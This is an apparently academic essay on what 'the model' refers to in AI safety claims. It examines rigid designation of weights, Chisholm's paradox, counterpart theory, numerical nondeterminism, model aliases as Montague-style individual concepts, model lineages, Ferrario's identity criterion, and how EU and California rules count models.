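To use "a" rigidly, we have to be able to talk about a in situations other than the actual one, but this commits us to little about what a is like in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two people can agree that "Shakespeare" is rigid and disagree about whether Shakespeare could have had different parents. Similarly, two engineers can agree that "a" is rigid and disagree about whether a could have had different numbers in it.

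If a set of weights could not have contained different numbers, then a single training step produces a different set, even if it changes only the last digit of one number. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports how far fine-tuning moved the weights of one released model. In one fine-tune, they moved a distance of 6.34, which is less than 0.5% of the released weights' overall size of 1427.2 on the same scale. Yet in three layers taken from the beginning, middle and end of the network, only 6% or 7% of the numbers stayed exactly the same. On this strict view, the result is a different set of weights, however small the overall change.

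Many people will find this view too strict. An engineer may say, "The model would have been safer if we had stopped training a day earlier," and she seems to be talking about the model she has. If we take her literally, that same model could have had slightly different weights, though presumably not completely different ones.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1967 how such concessions add up. Futility Closet's *Chisholm's Paradox* (2010) retells his example, in which Adam lives to 930 and Noah to 950. They might have swapped ages, or ages and names, or ages, names and hat sizes, and so on until each has all the other's qualities, and it is then hard to say what makes one of them Adam.

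*Chisholm's Modal Paradox(es) and Counterpart Theory* (Ramachandran 2020) uses a version of the paradox with a ship and its planks, drawing on work by Hugh Chandler and Nathan Salmon. The same argument applies directly to weights. For any other model z with the same architecture as a, let n be the number of places where their weights differ, and let Pₖ(a) mean that a has z's weights in k of those places and its own everywhere else. The symbol ◇ means "it could have been that".

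1. As things are, a has all its own numbers: P₀(a).
2. A small difference is tolerable, so a could have had one of z's numbers: ◇P₁(a).
3. If a had been like that, another small difference would have been tolerable too. So it could have been that a could have had two of z's numbers: ◇◇P₂(a).
4. After n steps of this kind we reach ◇◇…◇Pₙ(a), with n diamonds.
5. If whatever is possibly possible is simply possible, all the diamonds reduce to one: ◇Pₙ(a). So a could have had exactly z's weights.
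6. But we allowed only that a could have been slightly different, so we have contradicted ourselves.

Since z was arbitrary, the argument would show that any set of weights could have been any other set with the same architecture. That would make the fixed reading unusable for anyone who lets R include such situations, because "The weights a could never do X" would be false if any weights with that architecture did X.

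Chandler and Salmon reject the argument at step 5 because they deny the S4 axiom, the rule that whatever is possibly possible is possible. Something that would have been possible for a, had a been slightly different, may not be possible for a as it is. The philosopher David Lewis objected that the situations they exclude are still possible worlds, and asked what justifies ignoring them. Salmon answered that a "world" in this sense is only an abstract way for things to be, and that some of these ways are impossible, such as one according to which 2 + 2 = 6.

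Ramachandran accepts that answer but thinks the solution still fails. People who say that a ship could not have had entirely different planks often mean that this is impossible outright, as it is impossible for a human to be an elephant. Salmon has to concede that it is possible at n removes. Ramachandran also adapts a case from Timothy Williamson that does not rely on the S4 axiom. A computer is about to choose at random from a series of plank collections for a new ship, each differing from the next by one plank, when the power fails and nobody builds the ship. By the tolerance principle, neighbouring collections would have made the same ship. But then so would the first and last collections, which have no plank in common. A cancelled training run with a long series of nearly identical candidates would raise the same difficulty.

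### Lewis's counterparts and their price

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transworld Identity*, Lewis's own solution was that each individual exists in only one possible world but has counterparts in others, which are individuals that resemble it. George Eliot could have been a scientist because one of her counterparts is a scientist. On this account, the set of weights *a* could have had one different number if one of its counterparts has that number.

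Resemblance, unlike identity, doesn't always carry over from one end of a series to the other. In a long row of paint samples, each may look like its neighbours although the first is white and the last is black. So a's counterpart can have a counterpart that is not a counterpart of a. Step 3 of the argument is then about a counterpart's counterpart, and nothing follows about a. Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as real as ours, but one can use his theory without that belief, as Ramachandran does.

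Kripke made the best-known complaint against counterparts. If "Humphrey might have won the 1968 election" means only that somebody very like him wins in another possible world, Humphrey would hardly care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar complaint about time: if all that will exist tomorrow is a person similar to you, this should bring you "no comfort at all". The complaint has less force for weights, because an engineer who wonders how *a* would have behaved with one number changed will readily run an altered copy and accept the result as her answer. But she is then learning about *a* from tests on other weights, and much of the support for the fixed view came from separating claims about *a* from such tests.

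Counterpart theory also has logical problems, which Ramachandran sets out for the system Lewis published in 1968. In that system everything exists necessarily, so "Orrery might never have existed" is false. The ordinary inference from "a could do X" to "a or b could do X" can also fail, because we assess the second sentence only in worlds that contain counterparts of both a and b. Suppose a has a counterpart that does X in a world where b has no counterpart. If no counterpart of a or b does X in any world that contains counterparts of both, the first sentence is true and the second is false. An auditor could therefore make a correct warning incorrect by adding "or" and the name of a second model. The system also still allows that a could have had z's weights at n removes, which was Ramachandran's complaint against Salmon. He takes these faults as reasons to revise counterpart theory, but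 still thinks some form of it is the best answer to the paradox.

For AI models, we must also say what kind of resemblance counts. If closeness of weights counts, Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-following variant are close counterparts, with scores of almost 1, even though they behave so differently. If closeness of behaviour counts, doing X makes a set of weights less like a. Someone who wants "a could never do X" to be true can then exclude those weights from a's counterparts by demanding a closer resemblance. Lewis accepted that the relevant standard of resemblance varies with context, which brings back Quine's worry that what is possible for a thing depends on how we describe it.

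For most safety claims, it is simpler to accept the strict answer that a could not have had different numbers. This sounds wrong for ships, and Ramachandran rejects it for them, but a list of numbers is more like the number 9 than like a ship, and nobody thinks 9 could have been slightly larger. The engineer's remark about stopping a day earlier still makes sense if it is about the training run, which could have produced different weights. Whether a could have had other numbers doesn't matter as long as R varies only the prompts. It does matter if R includes fine-tuning, and anyone making the claim must then state explicitly that it covers weights made from a.

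### The same weights under different running conditions

Even if a model's weights are fixed, its outputs may not be. Computers round the results of calculations, and the rounding depends on how they do the calculations. For example, half precision, a 16-bit format that many language models use, cannot represent 2049. If we add 1 to 2048, the result rounds to 2048, and adding another 1 gives 2048 again. If we add the two 1s first and then add 2048, we get 2050.

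Different hardware or serving software may add the same numbers in different orders, which usually produces tiny differences in the results. But a model picks each token by comparing scores, so when two candidates almost tie, rounding can change which one is picked, and the rest of the answer continues from there. Two servers with identical files can therefore return different text for the same prompt. In principle, X might appear on one server and not on the other.

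Providers can also quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) prompts a language model to judge whether it is running on quantised weights, and the prompts describe the original and quantised weights as two states of the same model. This wording is only slight evidence of how engineers talk, but it conflicts with the strict view. Quantising changes the stored numbers, so it produces a different set of weights, and the new file has a different hash. The auditor can therefore tell a quantised copy from the original if she has both files, but she can't use a hash to detect that a server is running the original file with different arithmetic.

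The same fact is also a problem for Chalmers's definition. Architecture and weights together determine a function in exact arithmetic, but no real server computes precisely that function. An auditor tests one server's approximation, and another server may approximate the function differently.

A defender of the fixed view can reply that a careful claim must name the running conditions as well as the weights, as in "At this precision, with this serving software and these settings, a could never do X." We can then keep "the model" as a name for a and treat the conditions as a limit on R, or we can say that the claim refers to the weights and conditions together. The second reading is close to Ristea and Mavroudis's position that a safety claim refers to the configuration somebody evaluated.

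The first way is better for some purposes, because we can ask whether a would still avoid X at a lower precision. On the second, changing the precision changes what the claim is about, so we have to ask how one configuration resembles another. In either case, how narrowly a developer should state the conditions depends on who will run the weights. A developer that runs them only on its own servers can reasonably limit the claim to those servers. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run them at any precision, and the public learns little from a claim limited to one precision.

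### Published weights and next month's users

The fixed view works best for published weights. Once a file has been released for download, the developer can't update the copies that other people hold. Two laboratories can check that their file hashes match, run the same prompts under the same conditions and compare results. If the results differ, they know that the weights are not the cause. A true claim about a fixed set of weights also covers stolen copies and copies that people keep after the developer has withdrawn the model.

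A customer of a hosted model can't compute a hash of the weights because she doesn't have the file, so she relies on the provider's word that a snapshot name still refers to the same weights. Even if a safety claim specifies exactly which weights it covers, she may be unable to tell whether she is using them.

The view is also no help to someone who wants to know about the product he will be using next month. OpenAI's June and August updates to "chat-latest" were about six weeks apart. If the second update replaced the weights, a claim about the ones behind the alias in July described what customers were using for at most about six weeks. The replacement could not make the claim false, so OpenAI could have gone on repeating it truthfully. Similarly, in July the hospital's purchasing officer has a true claim about weights his hospital no longer uses and no claim about b.

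## The view that the phrase means whatever carries the product name

By July the purchasing officer needs to know about b, because b now answers his staff. On a rival view, "the model" in January's announcement meant whatever carries the name Orrery at the time in question, so the announcement has covered b since the day the company gave b that name. This view has had little defence in print as an account of safety claims, but linguists have worked out in detail how a phrase can behave this way.

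### What buyers rely on

When a hospital leaflet says that the anaesthetist on duty is always fully qualified, readers take it to mean whoever is on duty during a patient's operation, not whoever was on duty when the leaflet was written. The promise wouldn't matter to patients otherwise. Buyers of a hosted model are in a similar position. They can't inspect the weights or keep a copy, and the contract, the invoice and their own software all use the product name. If the provider replaces the weights under that name, a promise about the old weights doesn't protect buyers from anything the new ones do.

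Researchers also keep using a term while the things it refers to change. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) searched 7,650 papers from ten language-processing conferences held from 2020 to 2023, and found that the share mentioning language models rose from 35% to 84%. The models these papers referred to changed so much that Zhu and Rzeszotarski compare the term to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks were replaced one by one. Papers at the last conference used the general term 168% more often than growth in the topic alone would predict, but mentions of specific models had not clearly increased since 2020. A reader in 2023 could therefore easily apply an old remark about "language models" to systems its author had never seen. However, this evidence concerns a collective term, and people may treat product names differently.

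Users also complain that "the model got worse last week". A fixed set of weights can't get worse, but the complaint makes sense if the product name now refers to different weights that give worse answers. A change to a filter or a system prompt could have the same effect, though.

### Why ninety is not rising

The logician Richard Montague, who applied the mathematical methods of formal logic to English, developed a tool for phrases whose referent changes. He used it in a 1973 paper to solve a puzzle that he credited to the linguist Barbara Partee:

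- The temperature is rising.
- The temperature is ninety.
- Therefore, ninety is rising.

The premises can both be true, but the conclusion is absurd. Yet the argument seems to follow Leibniz's Law: if x has a property and x is identical to y, then y has the property too. Löbner's *The Partee Paradox* gives an ordinary example of the law. If Rachel's roommate is in the café, and Rachel's roommate is Monica, then Monica is in the café.

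The linguist Ray Jackendoff tried to avoid the puzzle by denying that "the temperature is ninety" states an identity. He took it to place the temperature at a point on a scale. But the puzzle also arises when two cities are compared. If the temperature in Chicago is rising and is the same as the temperature in Sydney, it doesn't follow that Sydney is getting warmer. The puzzle doesn't depend on numbers either. In an example from Donald Trump's first term, the president of the United States will change in 2021, and the president is Melania Trump's husband. If "change" means that somebody else will take over, it doesn't follow that Melania Trump will have a different husband.

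Montague's solution was that the two premises are about different things. At each moment in each possible situation, "the temperature" has a value, which he called its extension. "The temperature is ninety" is about the value now, while "the temperature is rising" is about the intension, the function that returns all these values, and how it behaves over a stretch of time. If we write T for the function, the premises are:

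- rising(T)
- T(now) = 90

Leibniz's Law would let us replace T with 90 only if T itself were 90, and the second premise doesn't mean that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) lists the example among several classical puzzles that intensions made it possible to handle.

Montague adopted Rudolf Carnap's term "individual concept" for a function of this kind whose values are individuals. The function n, which returns the weights behind a name, is an individual concept. On the view under discussion, "the model" contributes n itself to a safety claim, and a is only n's value in January.

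### An alias that changed

Suppose the company offers an alias, "orrery-latest", and moves it in July from the snapshot "orrery-a" to the snapshot "orrery-b". In August somebody argues:

1. The model behind orrery-latest changed in July.
2. The model behind orrery-latest is orrery-b.
3. Therefore, orrery-b changed in July.

If "changed" means that one model replaced another, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Premise 1 is about the function, whose value was a in June and b in August. Premise 2 gives only the August value. We can't substitute "orrery-b" into premise 1, because a snapshot name has the same value at every date.

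If "changed" means that a single model became different, the argument is valid but premise 1 is false, because the company altered neither a nor b. Anyone who mixes up the two senses will accuse the company of tampering with a snapshot when it has only moved an alias.

Löbner explains which nouns and verbs allow the function reading. Nouns such as "price" and "president" have exactly one value at a time for whatever they apply to, so a book has one price and a country has one president. "Model" on its own is more like "apple", since there are many models. But "the model behind orrery-latest" has one value at a time, because the alias points to one snapshot. Context can also supply the missing part, so "they changed the model" is about the model we were using, just as "she changed her shoes" is about the shoes she was wearing.

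"Change", "replace" and "appoint" readily apply to roles, but "grow" and "worsen" are more restricted. Löbner observes that if Johnny has left his girlfriend for somebody taller, nobody could seriously say "Johnny's girlfriend has grown a lot recently". With a concrete noun, these verbs describe a change in one individual, and only with an abstract noun can they describe a change in a value, as in "the number of students has grown".

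This weakens the evidence from everyday complaints. If "model" works like "girlfriend", then "the model got worse last week" should describe one thing that deteriorated. That fits the view that a product persists through its changes better than the view that different things carry the name in succession. A defender could answer that users are talking about the quality of the answers, which is abstract. Löbner's rule also seems to have exceptions, since "the food in the canteen has got worse" is natural even though the food is different each day. Still, "they changed the model" is better evidence for this view than "the model got worse".

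Verbs of knowledge raise a similar puzzle. Sue may know the price of a book's first volume but not the price of the second, even though the two prices are equal. Likewise, an auditor may know orrery-b thoroughly and still not know the model behind orrery-latest, because nobody has told her that it is orrery-b. A customer who uses orrery-latest can't tell whether her report on orrery-b applies to the model he is using until he finds out which model the alias points to.

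Most later linguists dropped this part of Montague's system. He had a single rule for combining subjects with verbs, so to handle a few verbs like "rise" he had to treat every verb as applying to functions. He then needed an extra postulate for each ordinary verb so that only the current value mattered. Löbner would use two rules instead. Others have found new uses for individual concepts. *Counting Configurations* (Krifka 2009) applies them to outfits. Three shirts and four pairs of trousers make twelve outfits, but they can't dress twelve people at once. Similarly, a provider that lists twelve identifiers may have fewer than twelve sets of weights.

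Montague's analysis also has trouble with Gupta's syllogism, which adds "necessarily" to the identity premise. Suppose the company links two aliases, orrery-latest and orrery-default, so that they point to the same snapshot at every date, whatever happens. If the model behind orrery-latest changed in July, the model behind orrery-default surely did too. But on Montague's analysis, "the temperature" can stand for different functions at different moments. Two descriptions could then have the same value at every moment without ever standing for the same function, and the inference would fail.

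The linguist Peter Lasersohn proposed in 2005 to solve both puzzles by treating a description as presupposing that exactly one thing fits it. Romero (2008), in *The temperature paradox and temporal interpretation*, replies that the two arguments differ because of how we interpret their premises in time, regardless of which theory of descriptions we choose. The alias example suggests how this could work. "The model behind orrery-latest is orrery-b" is true in August but was false in June, and a claim about a change in July concerns both months. The linked aliases match throughout the period, so a claim about one also holds for the other. Whichever theory is right, we can safely reason from a statement that an alias "is" a certain snapshot only for the period in which the statement is true.

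### Is an alias a description or an indexical?

An alias might be short for a description, such as "the snapshot now recommended". It might also be an indexical, a word like "I" or "today" whose reference depends on who uses it or when. The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished an indexical's character, which is the rule for using it, from its content, which is what it contributes on a particular occasion. The character of "I" is the rule that it refers to whoever is speaking, so when Anna says "I", the content is Anna.

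The rule picks out Anna but does not become part of what she says about herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Kaplan's example "I might have remained silent". When Anna says this, it is true, because she could have kept quiet. If "I" meant "whoever is speaking", the sentence could also mean that someone might have been speaking and silent at once.

On the indexical model, "orrery-latest" refers to the snapshot the alias points to when somebody uses it. Servers apply a rule like this when they look up an alias for each request. Ristea and Mavroudis's function r(i; c), which maps an identifier and a context to a configuration, has the same form as Kaplan's character.

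On both models, the alias refers to a when used in January and to b when used in August, so we can't tell the two models apart by watching the alias over the year. They differ on claims made at one moment about how things might have been. Suppose c does X and a doesn't, and an engineer says in January, "If we had launched c, orrery-latest would do X."

| "orrery-latest" in January | What it picks out in the situation where the company launched c | The engineer's sentence |
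|---|---|---|
| Description: "the snapshot now recommended" | c | true |
| Indexical | a | false |

The engineer's remark sounds true, so aliases probably work as descriptions at least sometimes. But neither a description with "now" nor an indexical gives the purchasing officer the reading he wants of a statement made in January. In "orrery-latest could never do X", the description with "now" produces the launch reading, and the indexical produces the fixed one. He needs a description without "now", such as "whatever snapshot the alias points to".

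The indexical model does help him if the claim stays on display. Suppose the company's documentation page reads "orrery-latest does not do X" and stays online after July. If the moment of use is the day of publication, the page is still about a, but if it is the moment when a customer reads the page, then from July on the page is about b, although nobody has edited it. A shop sign that reads "We are now open" works in the second way. A shopkeeper who forgets to turn it round misleads people who arrive at midnight, even though the sign was correct when she put it up. By the same reasoning, the company is responsible for checking its page whenever it moves the alias.

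### Kripke's modal argument and names for roles

Product names themselves present a harder problem. Kripke argued that a name can't mean the same as a description, because the two behave differently with words like "might". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with two sentences:

- The teacher of Plato and Xenophon might not have been human.
- Socrates might not have been human.

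The first has a true reading, because both boys might have grown up without a teacher, but the second is false. If "Socrates" meant "the teacher of Plato and Xenophon", we could swap the name and the description without turning a truth into a falsehood.

The same test counts against the view that "Orrery" means "whatever carries the name Orrery". The company might have sold its model as Comet, so it seems true that Orrery might not have carried the name Orrery. But it could not have happened that whatever carried the name Orrery lacked it.

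One reply is that the argument doesn't apply to the claim in question, because the claim uses "the model", which is a description. This is correct, but developers often use the product name instead, and most people would be surprised to learn that the two wordings of a promise covered different things.

A more interesting reply is that the name is rigid but names a role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, following Rothschild, that a description can refer either to an individual or to a role, much as "the tiger" can refer to one animal or to the species. The sentence about wolves then means that a non-human might have filled the role of teacher to Plato and Xenophon. If there are roles to refer to, a name can refer to one, so "Orrery" could name the same service in every situation and at every date, while the weights that provide it vary.

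"Orrery" rigidly names the function n, not any of its values. The name passes Kripke's test for rigidity because no other service might have been this one, although other weights might have provided it. Yet "Orrery could never do X" has the bearer reading, since a service does X only when the weights behind it do. So we can accept Kripke's argument about names and still hold that a safety claim covers b.

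This reply needs a rule for moving from the role to its occupant, because a role doesn't write text. The rule works for outputs, but not for everything people say about a product. Orrery may have been on sale for three years while its current weights are only a month old. Speakers switch between the service and the weights without noticing, and a safety claim that mentions both Orrery's track record and its test scores may refer to the service in one part and the weights in the other.

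Rothschild, in *Presuppositions and Scope*, questions the modal argument. The argument relies on a contrast between names, which always keep their referent under "might", and descriptions, whose referent can vary. Rothschild points out that many descriptions normally keep their referent too. "I might have married the deserter" is normally about the actual deserter, even if somebody else could have deserted, whereas "Adlai Stevenson might have been the president" easily describes a situation in which Stevenson won the election.

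The difference depends on what the people in the conversation take for granted. A description can refer to different things across a range of situations if they all assume that exactly one thing fits it in each situation, and that it isn't always the same thing. Rothschild calls these role-type descriptions. He argues that once we treat descriptions as presupposing a unique fit, the modal argument loses its force against description theories of names.

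Adverbs of frequency show the same pattern. "The mayor is usually a Republican" can be about a series of mayors, but "the man in the car is usually nice" is about one man unless the context suggests a series of cars. "Never" seems to work like "usually" here, so the test applies to "the model never does X". Engineers and experienced buyers know that providers serve new models under old names, so they can easily hear the claim as covering a series of models. Someone who thinks of Orrery as a single finished program will hear a claim about that program.

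English uses "the" for both kinds of description, so the article doesn't show listeners which kind is meant. Rothschild cites a report that Fering, a dialect of North Frisian, has two definite articles, one of which marks descriptions much like the role-type ones. English speakers can still prompt the assumption as they talk. In one of Rothschild's examples, a guest says that by arriving sooner he might have become "the person in charge of hats", and his listeners will assume that the party would have had one such person in any case. Similarly, a developer that promises that "the model will meet this standard in every release" leads its customers to think of a role.

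### Predictions and commitments about future models

An auditor will object that nobody can test a claim about every future model that carries a name. In January the company may not have trained b yet, and tests on a provide little evidence about b and even less about weights that the company will never release. On this view, a developer that says "the model could never do X" seems always to be claiming more than it can know.

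The objection is sound if the developer is making a prediction. A record of, say, ten releases in a row that didn't do X would give the prediction only weak support, because a developer usually replaces a model to offer a more capable one, and the new capabilities might make X possible.

A developer can also use the sentence to make a commitment, because it decides which weights carry the name. Before hiring any of next year's anaesthetists, a hospital can promise that they will be qualified, because it will check each one first. Orrery's developer might similarly promise, "Until the contract ends, we will use this name only for weights that have passed test T." The company can make this promise in good faith in January, when b doesn't yet exist.

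The commitment does not by itself make it true that Orrery could never do X. Two more premises are necessary:

- The company keeps the commitment.
- Weights that pass T do not do X in any admitted circumstances.

If the company releases b untested, it has broken its promise, even if b never does X and the claim about X is true. If b passes T but still does X, the company has kept its promise but the claim is false.

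Separating the premises shows what evidence the purchasing officer should ask for. To judge whether the company will keep its word, he needs to know who checks each release, what the company would lose by breaching its policy and whether it can change the policy during his contract. To judge whether T is good enough, he needs to know how often it has missed behaviour like X. The auditor's work on model a helps with the second question because it can show whether T finds X in a model known to do it, but it can't show that model b is safe.

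A commitment also limits which situations "could" covers. In Kratzer's terms, the claim is that the model could never do X in view of the company's release policy. This excludes situations where the company abandons the policy. That may be enough for a customer with a contract and a remedy for breach. A regulator may want to include those situations, and also ones where the company goes bankrupt and sells the name Orrery to a buyer that never made the commitment.

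## The view that versions are stages of one continuing thing

Suppose the company behind Orrery does go bankrupt. One buyer takes the name and puts it on unrelated weights. Another takes the old weights, trains them further and sells the result as Sextant. On the role view, January's claim about Orrery now covers the unrelated weights but not Sextant. Many people would say instead that Orrery is now called Sextant. They think of a model as one thing that changes over time, as a person does, and of its versions as stages of that thing.

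On this view, a series of versions is a lineage, in which each version develops from the one before, usually because a developer has trained the existing weights further. A lineage differs from a role such as president, which different people fill in turn without one becoming the next. If a company scraps its model and sells a competitor's under the same name, it ends the lineage even though the new model fills the same role.

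The view fits complaints that a model got worse and announcements that Orrery has improved. Such announcements seem to be about one thing that used to be worse. Nobody appears to have defended the view in print as an account of safety claims, but one philosopher has proposed a criterion for when an AI system survives a change, and European regulators count models in a similar way.

If b is a fine-tune of a, the lineage view gives the hospital's purchasing officer a claim that still covers his staff in July, but it gives the auditor no new evidence about b. People's character usually changes slowly, so we expect them to behave next year much as they do now. Fine-tuning, however, can change a model's behaviour abruptly.

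### A rigid name for something other than weights

Let L be the lineage that people call Orrery, and let s(L, t, w) be the weights that L has at time t in situation w. If a lineage does X whenever its current weights do, "Orrery could never do X" becomes:

∀w∈R ∀t ¬X(s(L, t, w), t, w)

This has the same form as the bearer reading but uses the lineage's weights instead of whatever weights carry the name. The two agree if the name stays with the lineage in every admitted situation. They can differ over c, the checkpoint the company might have launched instead of a. If a and c came from the same training run, Orrery could presumably have had the weights c, just as a woman who studied law could have studied medicine. If c came from a separate project, a different thing would have been called Orrery, and the claim about L doesn't cover it.

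"Orrery" is a rigid designator here, because it picks out L in every situation in which L exists, though L isn't any one set of weights. The claim is also de re. If L happens to be the company's oldest product, we can pick it out by that description instead, and the answer to what could happen to it will be the same.

How a phrase gets its referent is therefore a separate question from what sort of thing the referent is, and any answer to one can be combined with any answer to the other. Summing up the dispute as "de re means the weights, de dicto means the product" is a mistake because it treats the two questions as one.

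| | About weights | About a lineage |
|---|---|---|
| De re | The weights now behind Orrery are such that they could never do X. | Orrery, whatever weights it comes to have, could never do X. |
| De dicto | Whatever weights are behind Orrery at the time could never do X. | Whatever product line is the company's flagship at the time could never do X. |

The flagship might be Orrery this year and something else next year, so the last claim can apply to different lineages at different times. Even if a developer truthfully told a customer that it meant its claim de re, the customer still wouldn't know whether the claim covered July's weights.

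### Ferrario's criterion for the same system

A lineage needs a rule for which changes it can survive. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes one for AI systems. He starts from an old doubt about whether human-made objects have clear identity conditions. The strictest answer, that an object stays the same only if all its parts do, would mean that no object survives a repair. Carrara and Vermaas, two philosophers of technology, offered a looser answer based on what an object is for, the principle on which it works and the normal arrangement of its parts.

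Ferrario thinks AI systems mostly lack standard arrangements, and that what counts as working properly varies with the society that uses them. He therefore puts trustworthiness in the place of the working principle. A system has a trustworthiness profile, which is a set of explicit commitments that he calls contracts, such as "maintain accuracy above 90%". It also has a trustworthiness level τ, a number that sums up how well it is meeting them. In his simplest example, accuracy is the only commitment:

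- τ = 1 if accuracy is at least 90%
- τ = 0.5 if accuracy is at least 70% but below 90%
- τ = 0 otherwise

For Ferrario, a system is the same at times t₁ and t₂ if and only if it has the same function, profile and level at both. The same three conditions determine whether two systems at one time are identical. His introduction mentions only "compatible" levels, but his formal definition requires equal ones because identity is transitive. If a system could remain the same through any change in accuracy of up to five points, it would remain the same when its accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, and again from 88% to 84%, but a fall from 92% to 84% would make it a different system. Chisholm's paradox raised the same difficulty about small changes to weights. Using a few broad levels avoids the problem, but then even a tiny drop across a boundary makes it a different system.

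The criterion applies to whole systems. Ferrario treats a trained model as part of a system, so what he describes is closer to a configuration than to a set of weights. A system can get a different model and remain the same system. In one of his examples, two parcel-sorting machines with different deep-learning models start work on the same day. If they have the same function and profile, they are identical as sorting robots whenever their levels match. He says the warehouse's managers find this hard to accept because the machines differ so much in design and maintenance costs.

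The managers have a point, because there are two machines in the warehouse. Ferrario's criterion seems to specify when two systems are equivalent for certain purposes, which helps in deciding whether evidence about one applies to the other. But a lineage is supposed to be one thing that lasts, so its stages also need a common history.

History matters to Ferrario too. In another example, a bug in a fitness app gives some users worse workout plans, and the app's trustworthiness declines. Engineers replace the model but keep the same profile, and trustworthiness returns to its original level. Ferrario concludes that the old app did not persist, so the company may be justified in selling a new one at a higher price. By the formula alone, the app would have persisted, since its profile and level after the repair match those at launch. He rejects this because he also requires a continuous path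 between the two dates. He compares the app to a watch that somebody takes apart and reassembles, which he thinks is then a different watch, though most people would probably call it the same one.

### The criterion in the EU AI Act

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the European Union's AI Act already relies on something like his criterion for high-risk systems, such as those for biometric identification and border control. Under the Act, a provider must show that such a system meets a list of requirements before selling it, and must monitor it afterwards. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Recital 128, a system modified in this way should count as "a new AI system" and undergo a new assessment.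 Changes that the provider planned and had assessed in advance don't make it a new system.

The Act's intended purpose corresponds to Ferrario's function, and its requirements to his profile. But his criterion states exactly when a system persists, whereas the Act only gives conditions that are sufficient to make a system new. The Act also refers to high levels of trustworthiness without defining how to measure them, and it has no test for whether two systems on sale at the same time are the same.

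Ferrario applies the criterion to a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into low and high priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment. On this criterion, the clinicians are right unless the contracts allowed for these changes in advance and the system's level stayed the same.

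Ferrario suggests combining accuracy, safety and other measures into one score with a few plateaus, so that not every small fluctuation ends a system. A temporary fall in one measure may then be tolerable if the others remain high. When the score drops to a lower plateau, the provider should consider a new assessment.

### Can a system become untrustworthy?

Using trustworthiness to decide when a system persists causes trouble for promises about its safety. Suppose we apply Ferrario's criterion to Orrery, which launches at level 1.

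1. If a system has level 0.5 at some later date, it is not the system that launched at level 1.
2. So the system that launched at level 1 has level 1 for as long as it exists.
3. So it can never become less trustworthy.

The company can therefore promise that Orrery will never fall below its launch level and keep the promise without doing anything, because if the service deteriorates, Orrery has ceased to exist and the hospital is using something else. Since the promise is true by definition, the purchasing officer learns nothing from it about what his staff will get. The criterion also rules out improvement. If the company raises the level from 0.5 to 1, it has made a new system, so "we have made Orrery safer" is false.

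The circularity has limits. The criterion doesn't make every system trustworthy, since a system can launch at level 0.5 and stay there. It also doesn't settle how a system will behave in matters its contracts don't mention. Ferrario imagines a developer called Bob who cares only about accuracy. Bob's system could begin to treat some groups unfairly and still be the same system, so a claim that it will never do so is informative. With plateaus, even behaviour that the contracts do cover can get somewhat worse while the system remains the same one. But an aggregate score may then hide the change a customer is worried about, if a gain in accuracy offsets a loss of safety.

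So the criterion makes a claim about X circular to the extent that doing X would lower the system's level. Anyone who wants to make an informative claim about a lineage should decide what belongs to it on other grounds, such as descent from the same weights and control by the same developer. That leaves open whether a later stage does X.

Ferrario wants to know when a provider must repeat an assessment. For that purpose, it makes sense to treat a deteriorated system as new, because the old certificate should no longer cover it. But treating it as new would be perverse in a dispute over a broken promise, because it would excuse the company just when its product became dangerous.

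### How the law counts models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) come closer to the lineage view than any other official document. They concern a separate part of the AI Act, on models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities, and includes any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release. The Commission defines "model" this broadly because techniques such as quantisation and merging weights make it hard to say where one model ends.

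If Orrery's developer makes version b by training version a further, the Commission counts one model. If version b comes from a new pre-training run, there seem to be two, even though both are called Orrery. These lineages follow training history, so they can differ from those customers would trace by product name.

The rule is different when a company other than the provider modifies a model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic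 risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other.

Suppose the developer used 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a. The threshold is then 2 × 10²⁵.

| Who trains a further | Operations used | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 3 × 10²⁵ | Still the same model |
| Another company | 10²² | The other company does not normally become a provider |
| Another company | 3 × 10²⁵ | The other company normally becomes the provider of the modified model |

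Even if the developer and the other company each used 3 × 10²⁵ operations and ended up with identical weights, the European Commission would treat the two cases differently, because its rule determines each company's duties. The developer must keep its existing documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, continue assessing that risk. The other company takes on a provider's duties. According to the Commission's published answers to common questions, that company's documentation duties cover only the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must also assess and reduce that risk.

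The threshold also does not closely track changes in behaviour. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original computation. When the Commission set the threshold, it expected few modifications to reach it and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

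The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. They also don't apply to other EU laws, such as the law on liability. A court deciding whether January's promise covered b would therefore have to base its decision on something else.

The wording of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also suggests that a model can change substantially and still be the same model. The bill requires a developer of frontier models to publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". But both trigger the same report, so the developer doesn't need to tell them apart to comply with this duty. It does need to decide whether a modification is substantial, which the bill doesn't define. Instead, a large developer, with annual revenue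 above $500 million, must describe in its published safety framework how it decides.

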